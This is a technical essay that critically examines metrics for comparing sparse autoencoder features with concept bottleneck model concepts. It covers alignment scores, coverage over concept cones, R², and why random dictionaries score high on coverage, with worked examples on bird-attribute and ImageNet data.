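An SAE has to reconstruct everything in the activation, including backgrounds, lighting and other unlabelled properties. Most of its atoms should therefore match no bird attribute, and averaging over atoms penalizes the dictionary for each of them.

Imagine a dictionary of 4,096 atoms that contains an exact copy of all 168 concept directions. The other 3,928 atoms are unrelated to the attributes and match them only by chance. For $k = 1$,

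$$\rho_{\text{geom}} = \frac{168 \times 1 + 3928 \times 0.064}{4096} \approx 0.10.$$

If the dictionary had 16,384 atoms, the score would fall to 0.07, even though the dictionary would still contain every concept. The problem is worse for $k = 20$, because the score averages each exact copy's one correlation of 1 with 19 chance values, so even these atoms get only about 0.09. The dictionary as a whole scores 0.046, barely above the 0.044 of a random one. This calculation treats the concept directions as unrelated to each other, and overlapping concepts would raise the score. Still, the calculation suggests that a top-20 score of 0.07 reflects slightly raised correlations across many atoms rather than a few excellent matches.

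Averaging over concepts removes the penalty:

$$\frac{1}{q} \sum_{i=1}^{q} \max_j\, \lvert \text{corr}(d_j, w_i) \rvert.$$

The imagined dictionary scores 1 on this measure, no matter how many extra atoms it has. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) uses both viewpoints on synthetic data. It scores each SAE feature by its cosine with the closest true direction, and it also reports the share of true directions that at least one feature matches. One-to-one assignment also avoids penalizing extra atoms if the average includes only matched pairs, as in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark.

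The concept average is also biased, because it rises with dictionary size even when the atoms are random. In 2,048 dimensions, the best match to a given concept direction has an expected absolute cosine of 0.084 among 4,096 random atoms and 0.091 among 16,384. Useless atoms lower the atom average but not the concept average. Reporting both averages, each with its own chance level, would show whether a low score comes from missing concepts or from extra features.

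Rocchi and colleagues acknowledge that extra atoms lower the atom average. They prove that coverage, which measures how well several atoms together rebuild the concept directions, can be perfect even when most atoms match no concept. In the husky and wolf experiment, only a small subset of atoms was very similar to any given concept. They still describe assigning each atom to its closest concept as a one-to-one correspondence, which is impossible with 4,096 atoms and at most 70 concepts.

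### Similar atoms, different activity

Two features with identical atoms can be active on different photographs because their encoder vectors can differ. In the earlier example with stripes and background, suppose two features both have the correct atom for stripes, $(1,0)$. One has the encoder vector $(1,-3)$, which reads the stripes exactly, and the other has $(1,0)$, which reads mostly background. The cosine between the atoms is 1, but the readings have a correlation of only 0.32 before the ReLU.

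Conversely, features for a striped belly and a red wing may have atoms at right angles and still be active on the same photographs, because some species have both attributes.

Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) show in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* how much a search based on atoms alone can miss. They studied Pythia-160M, a small language model in which each layer adds updates to a running activation. They trained SAEs on the running activation after layers 7 and 8 and on an update made within layer 8. Across 20 million tokens of text, they looked for cases in which a layer 7 feature and an update feature together predicted a later feature. They then removed the update feature's contribution and measured how much the later feature changed.

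In 38,125 of these triples, the later feature changed by at least two standard deviations. In 88.0% of those, the later feature's atom had a cosine below 0.7 with the atoms of both other features. A threshold of 0.4 would still have missed 62.1% of them. A high cosine was informative, though. When the atoms of the update feature and the later feature had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70% of the triples showed a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all triples.

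The result was weaker in Gemma-3-4B, a larger model, where 53.6% of the strong triples fell below 0.7 on both cosines. The researchers tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates in that model. The study also measured influence between layers, not whether two vectors represent the same concept. A low cosine therefore does not mean that a correct match was overlooked, since a feature may well activate a quite different feature. The study still found that relations between features depend on when they are active, which the atoms do not show.

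Activity can be compared directly. If $Z_j$ is the list of activities of feature $j$ over all photographs and $C_i$ the list of the CBM's scores for concept $i$, the activation alignment score of Rocchi and colleagues is

$$\rho_{\text{act}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_i\, \lvert \text{corr}(Z_j, C_i) \rvert.$$

Its top-k version again averages the $k$ largest values. Unlike cosines, this score does not depend on the coordinates of the activation space. But it shares the geometric score's other weaknesses, since it averages over atoms, ignores the sign and rises with the number of concepts.

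Correlated activity also does not prove that a feature represents the concept. Suppose 20 of the 200 bird species have striped bellies, and each species has the same number of photographs. A feature that is equally active on all photographs of just one of those 20 species, and on no others, has a correlation of 0.21 with the striped-belly label, even if it responds only to the shape of the bird's head. A feature that correctly detects the stripes, but only in the half of the photographs where the belly is visible, has a correlation of 0.69 instead of 1, because the species-level labels also mark photographs with hidden bellies as striped.

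### Agreement on each photograph

Top-k F1 asks whether the most active features on a photograph correspond to the concepts that the CBM scores highest there. It first links each feature to one concept, the one with which its activity has the largest absolute correlation over the dataset. For every photograph, it then takes the $k$ most active features, replaces them with their linked concepts, and compares the resulting set $\hat{T}$ with the CBM's top $k$ concepts $T$:

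$$\text{precision} = \frac{\lvert \hat{T} \cap T \rvert}{\lvert \hat{T} \rvert}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\lvert \hat{T} \cap T \rvert}{\lvert T \rvert}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Suppose that $k = 3$ and the CBM's top concepts are "striped belly", "red wing" and "long beak". Suppose also that two of the three most active features are linked to "striped belly" and the other to "black eye". Then $\hat{T}$ has two members, and only "striped belly" is correct, so the precision is 1/2, the recall is 1/3 and the F1 score is 0.4.

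Ignoring the sign of the correlation causes a more serious error here than in the alignment scores. A feature for solid-coloured bellies might have its largest absolute correlation with "striped belly", even though that correlation is negative. The measure would then count high activation of this feature as a prediction of stripes.

The ranking of features is also partly arbitrary. Droste and colleagues point out that some SAE features have much larger activities than others, so raw activities are not directly comparable. A feature with a large typical activity will often be in the top $k$ even when its activity is unusually low for that feature. Dividing each activity by the feature's standard deviation would reduce this problem.

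The F1 expected by chance also depends on $k$, and is 0.12 when choosing 20 of 168 concepts at random but 0.03 when choosing 5. If some attributes are in the CBM's top $k$ for most birds, a set of features linked to those attributes will score above chance without distinguishing one bird from another.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each SAE feature to its closest true direction, then use an F1 score to test, over many samples, whether the feature is active exactly when that direction is present. This score evaluates single features, whereas top-k F1 evaluates the mix of features on each photograph.

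### Crowded and redundant matches

When many features share a best match, an average does not reveal it. Rocchi and colleagues therefore calculate the share $p_i$ of features linked to each concept and the entropy of these shares,

$$H_{\text{match}} = -\frac{1}{\log q} \sum_{i=1}^{q} p_i \log p_i,$$

which is 0 if all features are linked to one concept and 1 if they are spread evenly. The values they print are between about 4 and 8, so they seem to have left out the division by $\log q$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso divide the number of different best matches by the number of SAE features. With 168 concepts and 4,096 features, that ratio could never exceed 0.04, so it is more useful when the true directions are at least as numerous as the features.

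Crowding can also occur because the dictionary contains near-copies of the same atom. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, measure this without any labels. Their dictionary disentanglement score for atom $i$, with all atoms scaled to length one, is

$$DI(i) = 1 - \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \max(0,\; d_i \cdot d_j),$$

and the dictionary's score is the average over its atoms. Only positive cosines count as overlap, so two opposite atoms are not redundant. All three SAE-based models they tested had high scores, and the two Matryoshka models were closest to 1. Alshami and colleagues caution that the score measures geometric redundancy and does not directly measure whether features are interpretable.

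The score is a weak test even of redundancy for large dictionaries, because it averages over all other atoms. A random dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 2,048 dimensions scores about 0.991. If every atom had one exact duplicate, the score would still be 0.991, since each duplicate adds only 1/4,095 to the average overlap. The largest cosine between an atom and any other would reveal the duplicates, because it would rise from about 0.08 to 1.

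Alshami and colleagues use a more sensitive measure for supervised CBMs. For each labelled concept, their purity score takes the gap between how well the best and second-best predictors match it. If the score were applied to SAE features, a gap near zero would indicate that two features match the concept about equally well, either because one duplicates the other or because each captures a different part of it.

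## Concept cones: rebuilding a concept direction from several features

If an SAE splits "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for the belly region, neither feature will match the concept direction well, but their sum might. Rocchi and colleagues therefore test whether several features together can rebuild each concept direction. They justify the test by arguing that CBMs and SAEs both do dictionary learning and differ only in the constraints they impose.

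### CBMs and SAEs as dictionary learning

Dictionary learning approximates a large collection of vectors by weighted sums of the vectors in one shared dictionary. Let each row of the matrix $A$ be the activation of one photograph, each row of $Z$ the code of that photograph, and each row of $D$ a vector of the dictionary. The aim is

$$A \approx ZD.$$

Many pairs of $Z$ and $D$ fit about equally well, so every method adds constraints. Rocchi and colleagues show that several older methods for finding concepts in image networks follow this scheme. ACE assigns each activation to exactly one dictionary vector, so each code has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. ICE requires the dictionary vectors to be at right angles to each other, and CRAFT allows no negative numbers in the codes or the dictionary. An SAE computes the codes with an encoder and limits how many features are active at once.

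In the same scheme, the rows of $W_c$ are the dictionary of a CBM and the concept scores $\hat{c}$ are its codes. Labels replace the sparsity constraint, since training minimises the errors in predicting species and attributes. Some researchers learn the rows from labelled photographs, while others take them from text descriptions, a bank of CAVs or the atoms of an SAE.

The ReLU in an SAE and the sigmoid in a CBM keep the codes from being negative. Rocchi and colleagues conclude from this that both kinds of model describe an activation by adding concept vectors, never subtracting them.

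### The cone and the containment hypothesis

The concept cone of a dictionary is the set of all sums of its vectors with non-negative weights:

$$C_D = \{\alpha_1 d_1 + \alpha_2 d_2 + \dots + \alpha_m d_m \;:\; \alpha_j \geq 0\}.$$

(In research on language models, "concept cone" can also mean a set of directions that all steer a model towards the same behaviour.)

Two atoms in a plane generate the wedge between them, which extends outwards without limit because the weights have no upper bound. A third atom inside the wedge adds nothing to the cone. But three atoms 120 degrees apart, like those in the earlier example of superposition, generate the entire plane, so the cone contains every direction in it, whether or not that direction is meaningful.

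An SAE's reconstructions do not exactly match its cone. The decoder bias shifts all of them by the same vector, and the limit on active features rules out most combinations. In a typical experiment by Rocchi and colleagues, about 20 of 4,096 features are active on each photograph, so the SAE outputs only sums of about 20 atoms, while the cone also contains sums of 200 or 2,000.

The containment hypothesis is that if an SAE's dictionary captures the meaningful structure of the activations, its cone should contain the CBM's cone or come close to it. Checking each concept direction separately is enough to test this, because any non-negative sum of vectors in a cone is also in the cone. The CBM's cone isn't expected to contain the SAE's, because many SAE atoms represent something other than the labelled concepts.

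Rocchi and colleagues add that a few atoms should suffice for each concept. A sum of "stripes" and "belly" could plausibly represent a striped belly, but a sum of 400 unrelated atoms explains very little even if it gives the right vector.

### Coverage

To test the hypothesis, Rocchi and colleagues solve a regression for each concept direction $v_i$. It looks for non-negative weights on the atoms that rebuild the direction, with a penalty $\lambda$ on the total weight:

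$$\alpha_i^* = \arg\min_{\alpha \geq 0}\; \Big\lVert v_i - \sum_j \alpha_j d_j \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_j.$$

Let $\hat{v}_i$ be the rebuilt direction, which is the sum of the atoms with these weights. Coverage is the squared length of all rebuilt directions as a share of the squared length of the originals:

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert \hat{v}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert^2}.$$

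Without the penalty, $\hat{v}_i$ is the point of the cone nearest to $v_i$, and the remainder $v_i - \hat{v}_i$ is perpendicular to $\hat{v}_i$. By Pythagoras' theorem, the coverage of a single concept is the squared cosine of the angle between the concept direction and the cone. A coverage of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, and 0.25 to 60 degrees.

Several atoms can rebuild a concept perfectly even if none of them matches it. Rocchi and colleagues prove this with two atoms in a plane, one on either side of the concept direction. Let the concept direction be $(1, 0)$ and let the atoms be 30 degrees above and below it:

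$$d_1 = (0.866,\; 0.5), \qquad d_2 = (0.866,\; -0.5).$$

Adding the two atoms with equal weights cancels the second coordinate. Weights of $1/(2 \times 0.866) = 0.577$ give exactly $(1, 0)$, so the unpenalised coverage is 1, even though neither atom has a cosine above 0.866 with the concept.

The same construction works at any angle below 90 degrees. At 80 degrees, each atom has a cosine of only 0.17 with the concept, and the two atoms point in almost opposite directions. Weights of 2.88 still rebuild the concept exactly, because the atoms' large components perpendicular to the concept cancel. Atoms for "stripes" and "belly" might combine meaningfully at moderate angles, but this kind of cancellation is little evidence that either atom is related to the concept.

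### What the penalty changes

The penalty discourages such cancellations, but it also lowers the score of perfect matches. Suppose a concept direction of length one is identical to an atom. With weight $\alpha$ on that atom, the loss is $(1 - \alpha)^2 + \lambda \alpha$, which is smallest at $\alpha = 1 - \lambda/2$. For $\lambda = 0.2$, the weight is 0.9 and the coverage is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. No other atom can make up the difference, because none is closer to the remainder than the matching atom.

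Rocchi and colleagues prove that coverage equals 1 if and only if the cone contains every concept direction. Their proof leaves out the penalty, although their definition of coverage includes it. With the penalty, a coverage below 1 does not show that a concept lies outside the cone.

The exact relation is easy to work out. At the minimum, every atom with a positive weight has the same dot product, $\lambda/2$, with the remainder $r = v - \hat{v}$. It follows that $\hat{v} \cdot r = \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j \alpha_j$, and expanding $\lVert v \rVert^2 = \lVert \hat{v} + r \rVert^2$ gives

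$$\lVert \hat{v} \rVert^2 = \lVert v \rVert^2 - \Big( \lVert r \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_j \Big).$$

The term in brackets is the loss that the regression minimised. Coverage therefore falls when the rebuilt direction is less accurate or takes more weight to rebuild. Adding atoms to a dictionary can never lower its coverage, because having more atoms to choose from cannot increase the minimum loss.

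For the three dictionaries above, the results are:

| Atoms | Best cosine with the concept | Coverage, $\lambda = 0$ | Coverage, $\lambda = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| one, identical to the concept | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| two, at 30 degrees on either side | 0.87 | 1 | 0.78 |
| two, at 80 degrees on either side | 0.17 | 1 | 0.18 |

The penalised version therefore matches the containment hypothesis more closely, but a coverage of 0.78 could equally mean that part of the concept is missing from the cone. Reporting the remainder and the number of atoms used for each concept would distinguish between the two explanations.

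Coverage also depends on the lengths of the concept directions. If one direction has length 3 and nine others have length 1, a dictionary that rebuilds only the long one has an unpenalised coverage of 9/18, or 0.5, even though it misses nine concepts out of ten. The penalty also lowers coverage more for short directions. When a direction of length $L$ points exactly along an atom and $L$ is greater than $\lambda/2$, its coverage is $(1 - \lambda/2L)^2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, this is 0.98 for a length of 10 but only 0.25 for a length of 0.2. The rows of a CBM can have quite different lengths, so scaling them all to length one before the regression would be better.

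### Predicting the codes with R²

Coverage depends only on the atoms. The photographs and the encoder do not enter the calculation, so an atom whose feature is never active counts as much as any other. Rocchi and colleagues also use a measure that depends only on the codes. They fit a linear regression that predicts the CBM's concept scores on each photograph from the SAE's feature activities, and report

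$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{t,i} (C_{ti} - \hat{C}_{ti})^2}{\sum_{t,i} (C_{ti} - \bar{C}_i)^2},$$

where $C_{ti}$ is the score of concept $i$ on photograph $t$, $\hat{C}_{ti}$ is the prediction and $\bar{C}_i$ is the concept's average score. An $R^2$ of 1 means that the predictions are perfect. An $R^2$ of 0 means that they are no better than always predicting the average.

The regression can use negative weights and as many features as it needs. Suppose an SAE's only atom represents stripes and a concept's direction is exactly opposite to it. The regression predicts the concept perfectly by giving the feature a negative weight, but the coverage is 0.

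Rocchi and colleagues construct a more striking case, in which $R^2$ is 1 although no feature resembles any concept. Take 100 independent concepts $z_1, \dots, z_{100}$, each of which is present (1) or absent (0) with equal probability. There are also 100 features, and each one adds up all the concepts and gives a tiny bit of extra weight to one of them:

$$s_j = (z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_{100}) + \varepsilon z_j.$$

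Every feature is nearly the same count of how many concepts are present. The highest correlation between feature $j$ and any concept is

$$\frac{1 + \varepsilon}{\sqrt{(1 + \varepsilon)^2 + 99}},$$

which is about 0.1 for small $\varepsilon$. Even so, the differences between the features reveal every concept. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a weight of about 99 on feature $j$ and about −1 on each of the others gives exactly $z_j$.

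Such a solution is fragile. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each feature lowers $R^2$ from 1 to about 0.2, even though the features have a standard deviation of about 5. Trained SAEs are unlikely to be this extreme, but the example shows why a good prediction from all features together does not imply that any single feature represents a concept.

There is a more ordinary reason to expect a high $R^2$. Before the sigmoid, a CBM's score for a concept is $w \cdot a + b$. If the SAE rebuilds the activation well, then $a \approx \sum_j z_j d_j + b_{\text{dec}}$, and

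$$w \cdot a + b \;\approx\; \sum_j (w \cdot d_j)\, z_j + \text{constant}.$$

This is a linear function of the code, with weights $w \cdot d_j$ that can have either sign. It holds for any vector $w$, including a random one, as long as the SAE's reconstruction is accurate along $w$. $R^2$ therefore partly measures reconstruction quality, which probably helps explain why Rocchi and colleagues found an $R^2$ of 0.71 even when they predicted the scores of a CBM with random weights.

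A regression with enough features can also fit scores unrelated to them. If there are more features than photographs, least squares can usually reproduce any scores exactly. The training and test sets of CUB each contain fewer than 6,000 photographs, while the larger dictionaries that Rocchi and colleagues train on ResNet-50 have 8,192 and 16,384 features. For dictionaries of this size, $R^2$ is informative only on photographs that were not used to fit the regression.

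### Biases and sets of active features

Features with the same atom can be active on different photographs because their encoder vectors or biases differ. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a feature's direction, bias and activation function together determine which inputs activate it. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, and changing the bias moves the boundary. In a TopK SAE, a feature can also be inactive because other features have higher values.

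The bias alone can make a large difference. Suppose a concept's strength is normally distributed, and a ReLU feature tracks it perfectly except that its bias is so low that the feature is active on only the top 1% of photographs. The correlation between the feature's activity and the concept's strength is then only about 0.22. Coverage and geometric alignment would not reveal this, since neither depends on the bias.

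Zhang and colleagues also propose representing a concept by the set of inputs on which several chosen features are all active, rather than by a sum of atoms. They compare this set with the set of inputs that show the concept. Each ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the inputs on which all the features are active are those whose activations lie in a convex region. A finite group of such features can therefore pick out a concept exactly in a finite set of photographs only if no other photograph's activation lies in the convex hull of the concept's activations.

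Both approaches have trouble with "striped belly". A bird with striped wings and a plain belly activates the features for stripes and for the belly region, so it belongs to the set where both are active. The sum of the two atoms would likewise describe this bird just as well as one with a striped belly.

### A standard CBM does not rebuild activations

The unification argument requires CBMs to map activations into a cone, as SAEs do. To show this, Rocchi and colleagues multiply each concept score by the corresponding row $w_i$ of $W_c$ and add up the results:

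$$\hat{a} = \hat{c}_1 w_1 + \hat{c}_2 w_2 + \dots + \hat{c}_q w_q.$$

Since the scores are non-negative, the sum lies in the cone of the CBM's rows, but a standard CBM never calculates this sum. Its classifier receives the list of concept scores, as Koh and colleagues describe. Rocchi and colleagues state that the CBM passes the sum to its classifier, but the classifiers in their experiments also receive the list of scores.

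One could reply that the sum contains the same information as the scores. This is true for a CBM that applies a sigmoid to a linear layer. If two activations $a$ and $a'$ lead to different scores, then

$$(a - a') \cdot (\hat{a} - \hat{a}') = \sum_i (w_i \cdot a - w_i \cdot a')(\hat{c}_i - \hat{c}'_i) > 0,$$

because the sigmoid always gives the higher score to the higher reading. The two sums must therefore be different, and some function of the sum could make the same predictions as the classifier, though it need not be a linear function.

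However, training a CBM does not make the sum resemble the activation, because the loss does not include a reconstruction error. In the earlier example with stripes and background, the exact reading direction for stripes was $(1, -3)$. A bird with one unit of stripes and no background has the activation $(1, 0)$, and its reading is 1. With no offset, the sigmoid turns this into a score of 0.73, and the sum is $0.73 \times (1, -3) = (0.73, -2.19)$. This is a worse reconstruction than the zero vector, because its distance from the activation is 2.2 and the zero vector's is only 1.

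Many CBMs also lack the non-negative scores that the argument relies on. In Koh and colleagues' joint and sequential versions, the classifier receives the concept scores before the sigmoid is applied, so they can be negative. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) turns an already trained network into a CBM by taking the dot product of its activation with each CAV and dividing by the CAV's squared length. These scores can also be negative.

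Some CBMs do rebuild the activation. In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) do this with CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same space. They use an SAE to find candidate concepts, have a language model name and filter them, and select a set whose text vectors rebuild the image vectors well. They then approximate each image vector by a sum of a few concept vectors, discard the remainder, and train a linear classifier on the rebuilt vectors. Because the classifier is linear, its output is a weighted sum of the concept scores, so the model is still a CBM.

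The rebuilt vectors keep nearly all the information needed to recognise birds. Gong and colleagues' model was 84.8% accurate on CUB, compared with 84.5% for a linear classifier on the original vectors. But their method does not require the weights to be non-negative, so a rebuilt vector can lie outside the cone of the concept vectors. If it did, the model would fit Rocchi and colleagues' description of CBMs in general.

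### Coverage of reading directions

Coverage also mixes reading directions (the rows of a standard CBM) with writing directions (the atoms). The rows are reading directions even in a CBM that needs no labelled photographs. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes training each row so that its readings across many images follow CLIP's scores for how well each image fits the concept's name.

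The example with stripes and background shows how much this can affect coverage. Suppose that neither strength is ever negative. The correct dictionary then has two atoms, $(1, 0)$ for stripes and $(3, 1)/\sqrt{10}$ for the background, and its cone is a wedge of about 18 degrees. The writing direction for stripes is one of the atoms, so its unpenalised coverage is 1. A CBM that reads stripes perfectly has the row $(1, -3)$, which lies well outside the wedge. The nearest point of the cone is $(1, 0)$, and the coverage is

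$$\frac{\lVert (1, 0) \rVert^2}{\lVert (1, -3) \rVert^2} = \frac{1}{10}.$$

A perfect dictionary and a perfect CBM therefore give a coverage of only 0.1. Adding an atom along $(1, -3)$ would raise the coverage to 1, even though no property in the example changes the activation in that direction.

Coverage can still be calculated for CBM rows, but its meaning changes. If a row is a non-negative sum of atoms, $w = \sum_j \alpha_j d_j$, then its reading of any activation is

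$$w \cdot a = \sum_j \alpha_j\, (d_j \cdot a).$$

If a row lies inside the cone, its reading is a weighted sum of the activation's dot products with the atoms, where no weight is negative. This is a weaker claim than saying the SAE has found the concept, because the SAE computes its feature activations with the encoder vectors, and these can be quite different from the dot products with the atoms.

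Researchers could compare directions of the same kind in two ways. They could test whether the CBM's rows lie in the cone of the SAE's encoder vectors, which would show whether a non-negative sum of feature readings, taken before the biases and the ReLU, gives the concept's reading. Or they could test whether the concepts' writing directions lie in the cone of atoms. The second test is closer to the original containment hypothesis, but even an SAE that rebuilds every activation perfectly could fail it, because some features may be less active when a concept is present and would need negative weights.

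## What the cone comparison found, and why random dictionaries cover more

Rocchi and colleagues found that an untrained SAE, whose atoms still point in random directions, had higher coverage than a trained one. For the image network ViT-B/16 and the ImageNet photographs, coverage was 0.914 for the untrained SAE and 0.013 for the trained one. The trained SAE should have scored higher if coverage measured how many labelled concepts an SAE has found. It did have a higher R², which measures how well the SAE's code predicts the CBM's concept scores, at 0.763 compared with 0.204 for the untrained SAE.

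### The sanity check

The experiments use ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, which learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and DINOv2, which learned from photographs without labels. Rocchi and colleagues trained SAEs from six families (ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, matching pursuit and archetypal) on each network's activations. The default is a TopK SAE with an expansion factor of 2 and 0.5% of its features active. That means about 20 active features out of 4,096 for ResNet-50, and about 8 out of 1,536 for the other two, whose activations have 768 dimensions. Most results are averages over three random seeds.

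The reference in the main experiments is a joint CBM trained on the same activations. It predicts 168 attributes for CUB and 3,545 concepts for ImageNet. A vision-language model labelled the ImageNet photographs, so the ImageNet reference reflects human judgement only indirectly.

In the table, the first number in each cell is for the trained SAE and the second for the untrained one. "Alignment" is the average of the geometric and activation alignment scores.

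| | Coverage | R² | Top-k F1 | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CUB | 0.248 / 0.650 | 0.957 / 0.850 | 0.092 / 0.060 | 0.083 / 0.060 |
| ViT, CUB | 0.195 / 0.750 | 0.807 / 0.707 | 0.129 / 0.073 | 0.092 / 0.092 |
| DINOv2, CUB | 0.139 / 0.737 | 0.860 / 0.771 | 0.124 / 0.090 | 0.127 / 0.102 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.172 / 0.868 | 0.709 / 0.318 | 0.137 / 0.038 | 0.208 / 0.101 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.013 / 0.914 | 0.763 / 0.204 | 0.172 / 0.047 | 0.343 / 0.134 |
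| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.010 / 0.868 | 0.767 / 0.267 | 0.151 / 0.048 | 0.353 / 0.164 |

The untrained SAE has higher coverage in all six rows. Rocchi and colleagues conclude that researchers must read coverage together with the other measures. An SAE with high coverage but low R² and low alignment has not found the concepts.

This works well on ImageNet, where the trained SAEs do far better on the other three measures. It works less well on CUB, where the untrained SAEs reach an R² of 0.71 to 0.85 and the two alignment scores for ViT are practically equal.

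The trained SAEs' F1 scores on CUB, between 0.09 and 0.13, are also close to the chance level of 0.12. On ImageNet, random choice would give only 0.006, so scores of 0.14 to 0.17 are much better evidence of agreement. For ViT and DINOv2, the measure takes the 20 most active features on each photograph, but only about 8 are active. Unless the code leaves out inactive features, more than half of the 20 are arbitrary.

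In a second control, Rocchi and colleagues kept the trained ResNet-50 SAE and compared it with a CBM that had random weights and the same number of concepts. Coverage fell from 0.248 to 0.098, F1 from 0.092 to 0.011 and alignment from 0.083 to 0.040, while R² fell only from 0.957 to 0.707. They take this as evidence that the labelled concepts matter to the scores. The F1 of 0.011 is far below the 0.12 for random choice. This could happen if most features are linked to a few concepts that rarely reach the CBM's top 20.

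### The researchers' explanation

Rocchi and colleagues attribute the high coverage of untrained SAEs to their random atoms, which are unstructured and spread out in every direction. They argue that training arranges the atoms around meaningful directions, which makes the dictionary more compact and its cone smaller.

They support this with the median distance between pairs of atoms, which is 1.4142 for a random dictionary, 1.3900 for one trained on CUB and 1.4051 for one trained on ImageNet. For vectors of length one, a distance $d$ corresponds to a cosine of $1 - d^2/2$, so the median cosines are 0, 0.034 and 0.013, and the median angles are 90, 88 and 89 degrees. Whether a difference of one or two degrees can explain a drop in coverage from 0.65 to 0.25, or from 0.91 to 0.01, depends on how large the cone of a random dictionary is. The difference seems too small, especially for the second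 drop.

### Wendel's theorem

The cone of a dictionary is the whole space unless all the atoms lie on one side of some flat boundary through the origin, that is, in a half-space. James Wendel calculated in 1962 how often random vectors do. If $m$ random vectors in $n$ dimensions are independent and each is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, then

$$P(\text{all in a half-space}) = \frac{1}{2^{m-1}} \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \binom{m-1}{i}.$$

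Morrison (2013), in *From bocce to positivity*, calculates the probability that $m$ random vectors in two dimensions all lie in a half-plane. If they do, exactly one of them has all the others within 180 degrees counter-clockwise of it. For each vector, the chance that the other $m - 1$ all fall on that side is $1/2^{m-1}$. There are $m$ candidates, so the probability is $m/2^{m-1}$, which is 1/2 for 4 vectors and 1/16 for 8.

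In more dimensions, the formula equals the probability of getting at most $n - 1$ heads in $m - 1$ tosses of a fair coin. If there are twice as many vectors as dimensions ($m = 2n$), this is the probability of getting fewer heads than tails in $2n - 1$ tosses. Heads and tails are equally likely to be in the minority, so the probability is exactly 1/2 in any number of dimensions.

Rocchi and colleagues' default dictionaries have exactly twice as many atoms as dimensions, so before training, the cone of each dictionary is the whole space with probability 1/2. In that case, it contains every vector, including every concept direction.

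With four times as many random atoms as dimensions, the probability that all the atoms lie in one half-space depends on the dimension. It is 0.033 for 12 atoms in three dimensions and practically zero in high dimensions. Hug and Schneider (2021), in *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones*, prove that this probability changes abruptly when the number of vectors passes twice the dimension, and that it approaches 0 or 1 exponentially fast on either side. For 8,192 random atoms in 2,048 dimensions, their bound puts it below $10^{-222}$. The cone of such a dictionary almost certainly contains every direction, so exact containment in it gives no information about the concepts.

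### How close a random cone comes

A cone can contain a particular concept direction without covering the whole space. Morrison shows that the probability that a fixed vector in $n$ dimensions is a non-negative combination of $m$ random vectors equals the probability of getting at least $n$ heads in $m$ fair coin tosses. For 4,096 atoms in 2,048 dimensions, this probability is 0.506.

Even when the cone misses a concept direction, it usually misses by very little. A symmetry argument like the one behind Wendel's theorem gives the average coverage without a penalty. Take a concept direction and a set of random atoms, and consider all $2^m$ ways of reversing some of the atoms. Any group of $k$ atoms, with $k$ less than $n$, is the group that the best reconstruction uses in exactly one of these cases. The atoms in the group must have the signs that make their weights positive, and the remaining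 atoms must have the signs that make them useless for reducing the error. The number of atoms used therefore has the same distribution as the number of heads $H$ in $m$ tosses, except that $n$ or more heads correspond to perfect reconstruction. If the random atoms favour no direction, a group of $k$ atoms rebuilds on average a share $k/n$ of the squared length. The expected coverage is

$$\frac{E[\min(H, n)]}{n}.$$

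This is 0.5 when there are as many atoms as dimensions, 0.994 with 4,096 atoms in 2,048 dimensions, and 0.990 with 1,536 atoms in 768 dimensions.

The untrained SAEs scored between 0.65 and 0.91, not 0.99, probably because of the penalty on total weight. Rebuilding a vector from random atoms takes a large total weight because no single atom is close to it. The best of 4,096 random atoms has a cosine of about 0.08 with a given direction, so a vector of length one needs a total weight of at least 12. In this setting, the penalty is the only part of the measure that keeps a random dictionary from scoring nearly 1.

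### What the penalised score of a random dictionary depends on

The atoms of a random dictionary are equally likely to point in any direction, so the dictionary covers all vectors of the same length about equally well. Its coverage can depend on the length of the concept directions, the size of the penalty, and the numbers of atoms and dimensions, but not on what the concepts are.

Rocchi and colleagues confirmed this in another experiment, using a random dictionary to rebuild a trained SAE's atoms and the trained dictionary to rebuild the random atoms. The last column of the table repeats the trained SAE's coverage of the CBM's concept directions.

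| | Trained atoms, rebuilt by random dictionary | Random atoms, rebuilt by trained dictionary | Concept directions, rebuilt by trained dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CUB | 0.515 | 0.096 | 0.248 |
| ViT, CUB | 0.625 | 0.262 | 0.195 |
| DINOv2, CUB | 0.626 | 0.113 | 0.139 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.508 | 0.139 | 0.172 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.624 | 0.450 | 0.013 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.623 | 0.267 | 0.010 |

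The researchers cite the asymmetry between the first two columns as evidence that the random cone is larger. The first column is also very uniform, at about 0.51 for both ResNet-50 dictionaries and between 0.623 and 0.626 for the four dictionaries in 768 dimensions, regardless of the network and the photographs. These numbers contain no information about what the trained atoms represent.

The same argument explains why the untrained ResNet-50 SAE covered 0.87 of the ImageNet concepts but only 0.65 of the CUB attributes. The penalty removes a smaller share of longer vectors, so if the penalty was the same in both cases, the difference must come from the lengths of the CBM's rows. Both values are above the 0.51 for atoms of length one, so the rows are probably longer than one.

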